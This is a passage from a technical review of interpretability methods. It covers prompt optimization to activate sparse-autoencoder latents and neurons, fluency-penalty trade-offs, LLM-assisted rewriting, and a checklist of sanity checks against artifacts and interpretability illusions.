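A lower activation might be acceptable if the prompts were easier to understand. To test this, three raters, one of them an author of the study, compared prompts from GCG, GCG with λ = 1, and ADAPT. They did this for 60 latents, the 50 above and ten on which a search had beaten the best dataset example. For each latent, they saw an explanation the authors had written, a set of dataset examples and the three prompts in random order.

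The scale ran from 1, for no recognizable pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples. A prompt received a 3 if raters could understand the pattern only with the help of the explanation and examples, and a 4 if the pattern was clear but took a different form, such as another language. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

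The penalty did not make GCG's prompts significantly easier to interpret, though it slightly narrowed the spread of ratings. Under plain GCG, prompts with higher activations received better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Activation accounted for about 42% of the variation in ratings, even though the search did not reward readable text. The sample included ten latents with high activations, which probably made this correlation somewhat stronger than it would be in a random sample.

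ADAPT received significantly better ratings than either version of GCG. This difference can't be attributed to ADAPT's late penalty, because ADAPT also searches differently from GCG.

A λ of 1 may have been too weak to test the idea properly. Most of the latents came from later layers, where activations tend to be large. Suppose a garbled prompt has an activation of 60 at 11 nats and a fluent one has 52 at 5 nats. With λ = 1, the garbled prompt still scores higher, 49 to 47. The stronger penalties would have reversed this order, but the raters did not see prompts from those runs.

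The test also measured how well a prompt matched an explanation the raters already had, but a researcher usually runs the search because no such explanation exists. Someone with only "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example," might not know which part to look at, so a fluent prompt could help more than it did in the ratings. On the other hand, a prompt that revealed a new kind of trigger could receive at most a 4.

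Cardoso and colleagues argue that fluency matters less for interpretation than for attacks on chatbots. An attacker needs natural-looking text to get past filters that block high-perplexity prompts, and interpretation has no such filter. An attack can also succeed through several mechanisms in the model, whereas a search on a latent specifies exactly what has to activate. Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts because they are looking for inputs that a model might receive in real use. A garbled prompt is less helpful for that, even if it identifies the latent correctly.

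### Rewriting the prompt with a second model

Graham and colleagues' two extensions of EPO can improve fluency without raising λ. One of them, EPO-Assist, gives GPT-4o the current prompts every 50 steps, ranked by activation. It instructs GPT-4o to look for common patterns and write new examples in natural language, including grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts. GPT-4o does not see Neuronpedia's description of the latent.

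EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA every 15 steps to replace some of the prompt's tokens. It keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and each of the others with 25% probability, so LLaDA replaces about 20 tokens in a 36-token prompt.

This selection can protect the wrong tokens, because the tokens where a latent fires are not always the ones that make it fire. If a latent fires on "foo" and the preceding words "the red" strengthen the activation, the method may protect "foo" and rewrite those two words. It would also protect a first token whose score comes only from massive activations.

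The improvements on latents were small. Within the cross-entropy range, EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60% of latents (confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%) and lost on 37%. EPO-Assist won on 57% and lost on 38%, but the confidence interval for its wins extends below 50%. The average normalized activations were 3.11 for EPO, 3.56 for EPO-Assist and 3.79 for EPO-Inpainting. About 90% of EPO's prompts were within the range, compared with 86% for each extension.

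When the score was the mean activation, EPO-Assist and EPO were almost level, at 48.5% and 47.5%, and EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 53.5%. The advantage therefore depends partly on which score is used.

Rewriting helped more on the story task, where the search edits one sentence to change the model's next word. Only 40% of EPO's sentences fell within the range, compared with 76% of EPO-Assist's. Within the range, EPO-Assist did better on 68.8% of stories. Over all sentences, however, it changed the model's prediction by an average of 1.74, compared with 2.40 for EPO. Graham and colleagues did not use EPO-Inpainting in this comparison because the target has no separate value for each token.

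The choice of rewriting model also shifts the balance. When Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the story task, the average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38 nats, and the average improvement in the target fell from 2.18 to 1.71. GPT-4o-mini wrote more natural sentences but followed EPO's prompts less closely. More of its sentences fell within the range, so it gave the better result in 60% of the comparisons there.

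Fluent writing alone is not enough to activate a latent strongly. GPT-4o also wrote prompts without EPO, using the dataset examples and Neuronpedia's description. The prompts within the range averaged 0.45 times the best dataset activation, and EPO beat them on 97.3% of latents. The gradient search is still needed to find what activates the latent, and the second model mainly improves the text around it.

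Neither extension adds much computing time. One step of EPO took about 1.05 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, while a call to LLaDA took 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o took 6.8 seconds. At the intervals given above, LLaDA makes a run about 3.5% longer and GPT-4o makes it about 13% longer.

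## Checking whether a strange prompt says anything about the feature

When the search ends, someone has to interpret the prompt. They may base their description of the feature on an artifact, such as a stray token that raised the score for an unrelated reason, or they may dismiss an odd prompt as a failure when it contains exactly what the feature detects.

### A stray token that looks like an answer

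The repetition latent in the chat version of Gemma 1 2B could easily have ended up with the wrong label. Someone who saw only the prompt with the unrepeated fragment " shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", might have decided that the latent had to do with mischief. The researchers who ran the search suspected that EPO had picked the fragment for its effect on the model's output. A latent's direct effect on the logit of token $w$ is roughly

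$$u_w\cdot d,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's output embedding and $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active. A high value means that the latent promotes the token in the output, not that reading the token activates the latent.

The set-up of the search may explain the mix-up. The researchers maximized the dot product of the residual stream with $d$, but the latent's real activation depends on separate encoder weights and a bias. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied and the residual stream starts from them, a token with a high $u_w\cdot d$ can raise the score just by being in the prompt. This explanation is an inference, and the researchers did not test it. If it is right, the fragment should add less to the latent's real activation, unless the encoder weights point in nearly the same direction as $d$.

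The same problem occurred with another latent, which fires on "hmm". Its prompts contained the fragment " unwarran", and the researchers found that the latent's direction raises that token's logit. Listing the tokens with the highest direct effects takes one matrix multiplication, and any token that appears both on this list and in the prompt is suspect.

### Odd text that contains the answer

The misspelling "exmaple" strongly activates the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, even though it looks like an artifact of the search. Thompson and colleagues list several prompts with such misspellings. One that ends in "(For exampl," has an activation of 8.06, compared with 7.34 for the fluent "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example". A reader who discarded the misspelled prompts would miss that the neuron responds to different spellings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on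 a single vocabulary entry.

They also found that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate the neuron more strongly, and they suggest that it detects several phrases at once. The activations they list only weakly support this. The combined prompts score between 6.71 and 8.85, but a garbled prompt that ends in the plain phrase "(so for example" scores 10.13. The rest of the text also differs between these prompts, so a proper test would keep the opening words fixed and change only the phrase.

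In Graham and colleagues' benchmark, the latent that fires mostly on the number 1 poses a different risk. Digits are among the most common junk in optimized prompts, so a researcher who trusted the latent's Neuronpedia description could easily have ignored every "1" and looked for the described concept in the remaining words. The same description misled GPT-4o, but the searches did not use it and found prompts that activated the latent strongly.

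When optimized text doesn't match an existing label, the label isn't always wrong. Dataset examples suggested that one Gemma 1 2B latent responded to things being prohibited, but the optimized prompts were mostly about meetings. The researchers concluded that their first interpretation was incorrect. They may be right, but "meetings" could also be an artifact, and we can't tell which from the prompts alone.

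### Why the highest-scoring text can mislead

Even a search that finds the true maximum may poorly describe what a target usually does. The "example" neuron, for instance, is specific to example phrases only above an activation of about 5. If it exceeded that level on one token in 10,000 and was between 2 and 5 on one in 100, the label "fires on example phrases" would be wrong for about 99% of the tokens on which the neuron is noticeably active.

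Text from a corpus has the same weakness. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. The top sentences from each corpus shared a clear pattern, but the three patterns had nothing in common, which the researchers call an interpretability illusion.

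To measure how common this is, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences from four corpora, without saying whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons and 14% of 29 random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora.

Part of the explanation is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region for each corpus, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar whatever the direction means. The results also depended on the reader, since one reader found patterns about three times as often as another. Within a single corpus, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, but this happened in all four corpora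 for only 1.9% of pairs.

These "neurons" were single dimensions of a vector that represents a whole sentence, so the figures may not apply to the feed-forward neurons in Pythia or to latents. But the same mechanism could affect a search. If a target has several unrelated regions of high activation, a search that ends in one of them won't reveal the others.

### The order of the checks

The following order puts most of the quick checks first. It also saves work, because there is little point in studying a prompt's words if its score comes from its first position.

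| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Print the norm at every position and find which position sets the score | Massive activations |
| 2. Put ordinary text in front of the prompt | Effects of position or missing context |
| 3. Replace tokens one at a time | Leftover tokens that don't affect the score |
| 4. Convert the prompt to text and back | Token sequences that no typed text produces |
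| 5. Repeat the search with new seeds | Accidents of a single run |
| 6. Search on random directions or an untrained model | Patterns that the method finds in anything |
| 7. Write ordinary sentences with and without the supposed pattern | Patterns that work only inside the optimized prompt |
| 8. Read dataset examples with middling activations | Labels that fit only the extreme |

For the first check, a norm at the scoring position that is many times the median points to massive activations. The second check tests whether the activation follows the pattern to later positions. The researcher adds openings of different lengths before the pattern and measures the target at the same words each time. If the activation persists, neither the absolute position nor the lack of earlier text produced it. If it falls, the score may still be genuine, because some features respond to the start of a document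 and others are sensitive to the topic of the opening. Trying several unrelated openings helps to separate these cases.

### Replacing tokens one at a time

Thompson and colleagues use the gradient to choose 32 replacements for each position, then run the model on each changed prompt. They record the largest and the smallest fall in activation at every position:

$$D_i = f(t)-\min_{w} f(t_{i\to w}),\qquad d_i = f(t)-\max_{w} f(t_{i\to w}),$$

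where $t_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at position $i$. A twelve-token prompt needs 384 forward passes, as many as one and a half steps of EPO.

The two numbers together distinguish several cases. Here are invented values for a prompt with an activation of 8.

| Token | Largest fall | Smallest fall | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle" | 0.4 | 0.1 | Makes almost no difference |
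| "for" | 5.0 | 0.6 | Matters, but other tokens can do its job |
| "example" | 7.5 | 6.8 | No tested substitute works |
| "**" | 0.9 | −1.2 | The search had not finished |

In the last row, the smallest fall is negative because one replacement raises the activation. Tokens chosen using the gradient are likely to do this, so they can make a position look less important than random replacements would. Using a mix of gradient-chosen and random replacements is safer.

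This check can also miss redundant triggers. If a prompt contains both "i.e." and "example" and either one is enough to activate the neuron, the neuron still activates when only one is replaced, so both look unimportant. The researcher can catch this by keeping only the suspected pattern and replacing everything else at once, several times with different words. If the activation stays high, the pattern is sufficient.

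### Re-encoding the text and using new seeds

Re-encoding matters most for misspellings, because the tokenizer may split "exmaple" into different tokens from the ones the search chose. If it does, the researcher has to measure the activation again.

Repeating the search with new random seeds shows whether a token was left over from one random start. If " shenan" never returned in twenty runs, it would probably be an accident. Frequent recurrence rules out chance, but the token could still be an artifact of a badly chosen target, because a token with a high direct effect on the score tends to be selected in every run.

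### Random directions and untrained models

The sixth check is whether the method would have produced an equally convincing result where there was nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

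The paper proposes running an interpretability method on the real model and on $B$ randomized versions, then comparing a measure of success $T$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomized versions with } T\ge T_{\text{real}}}{B+1}.$$

If the real model does better than each of 20 randomized models, $\hat p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If three of them match it, $\hat p = 4/21$, or about 0.19.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, by comparing them with probes on 100 randomized versions of the model. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on randomized models at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on randomized models only in the middle layers. The method can also confirm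 a finding. When probes predicted the locations of places from Pythia-160m's activations, those on the last layers clearly beat probes on versions with randomized blocks, although the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location.

The same idea applies to latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and they tested whether it could use the descriptions to recognize the tokens on which each latent fires. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. When they gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding,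 the scores fell almost to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

The latents from random models were simpler, however. The researchers calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens,

$$-\sum_w p_w\log p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is token $w$'s share of the total activation in the latent's top examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, while the random models' latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A finding such as "this latent fires on the number 1" can therefore be entirely correct without being evidence that the model learned anything.

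Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version froze the encoder weights, which largely decide when each latent fires. These baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding latents that match known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Such scores therefore cannot show that ordinary latents are meaningful, though the results don't prove that they are meaningless, because the other parts of each baseline still learned from data.

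A random direction in the same model is the most convenient control for optimized text. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on random directions, they measured only alignment and fluency, not whether people could find patterns in the prompts. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this with corpus text, and their readers found a pattern for 82% of 33 random directions, slightly more than for real neurons. A recognizable theme in a prompt is therefore weak evidence about the feature by itself.

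A researcher could run the same search three times on each of 20 random directions and mix the resulting prompts with the target's own. A reader who doesn't know which prompts are the target's would write a label for the target and for each random direction, and $T$ would be how well each label predicts activation on new text. The raw score is a poor choice for $T$ because directions differ in scale. Running the search on an untrained model would test whether the pattern depends on training, though if the target is a latent, this comparison requires a new autoencoder for the untrained model.

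Measuring the final prompt on a few hundred other targets is also worthwhile, because an optimized prompt that strongly activates many unrelated targets may just be an unusual text. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' Quora data, one question about a rap lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory, hypothesis-generating work from its requirements. Someone who uses a search only to get ideas can reasonably skip the sixth check, but anyone who publishes the resulting label should run it.

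### Testing the label on ordinary text

The seventh check is the first to test the label rather than the prompt. The label should predict how the feature responds to text that did not come from the search. The researcher writes pairs of ordinary sentences that differ only in the supposed pattern. For the digit latent, "She bought 1 ticket" could be compared with the same sentence containing "2", "11" and "one". The latent responds to the digit if only "1" activates it, and to the quantity if "one" does too.

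Testing sentences that each contain only one of the phrases also solves the problem of redundant triggers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of this problem inside a model. An output switches on if either of two units is active, and both units normally copy the input, so each unit alone looks like a complete explanation. Switching on one unit at a time while the input is off shows that both affect the output. Similarly, adding only "i.e." to a sentence with no other trigger shows whether "i.e." activates the feature by itself.

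A label that fails on ordinary sentences is wrong or incomplete, perhaps because the feature also needs a particular context. A label that passes may still describe only the strongest activations, so the eighth check looks at weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tests its labels on random fragments of text as well as top examples, which shows whether a label covers the feature's whole range of activations.

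*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar test for the neurons of its own models. GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from its top contexts, then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron is active. Ten are active passages, sampled in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires, and ten are inactive. Over 100 neurons, the smallest ordinary model scored 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5. The sparse model, which allows only a few neurons to be active at once, scored 0.866. Descriptions based on the top contexts were therefore little better than guessing for the ordinary model's neurons, even though the test favoured passages with strong activations.

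Examples that activate the feature moderately should come from several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron labels avoid the interpretability illusion by showing that each neuron's top prompts come from at least two parts of the Pile. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. The most useful comparison for an optimized prompt is a handful of passages at, say, 25%, 50% and 75% of the highest activation found in the dataset, drawn separately from news, fiction, code and conversation.

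### The three cases

The table applies the checks to the cases from the beginning of this section. "To run" marks a test whose result the researchers did not report.

| Check | Repetition latent and " shenan" | "Example" neuron | Digit latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and position | To run | To run | To run |
| Added opening | To run | To run; the phrase is at or near the end of most listed prompts | To run |
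| Token replacement | To run: swap " shenan" for an ordinary word | To run: keep only the phrase | To run: swap "1" for "2" |
| Re-encoding | To run | To run, especially for "exmaple" | To run |
| New seeds | To run: count how often " shenan" returns | Published: 60 runs, with example phrases in almost every prompt above 5 | Partly published: EPO-based searches found strong prompts |
| Random or untrained control | To run | To run | To run; single-token latents also occur in random models |
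| Written sentences | To run | To run: each phrase alone, then both | Partly published: GPT-4o's text missed the trigger; matched sentences to run |
| Middling examples | To run | Partly published: many optimized prompts up to 5 are unrelated; corpus text to run | Partly published: the latent fires mostly on "1" |

Of the three labels, the one for the "example" neuron has the most evidence. The case against " shenan" is only a suspicion, but it is easy to test. The researcher would measure the latent's real activation on the original prompt, on a copy with an ordinary word in place of the fragment, and on a copy with a different repeated token. If the activation stays high in both copies, the latent detects repetition and the fragment is irrelevant. If it drops only in the copy without the fragment, the latent responds to " shenan", and acting on the suspicion would have meant discarding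 an informative prompt.
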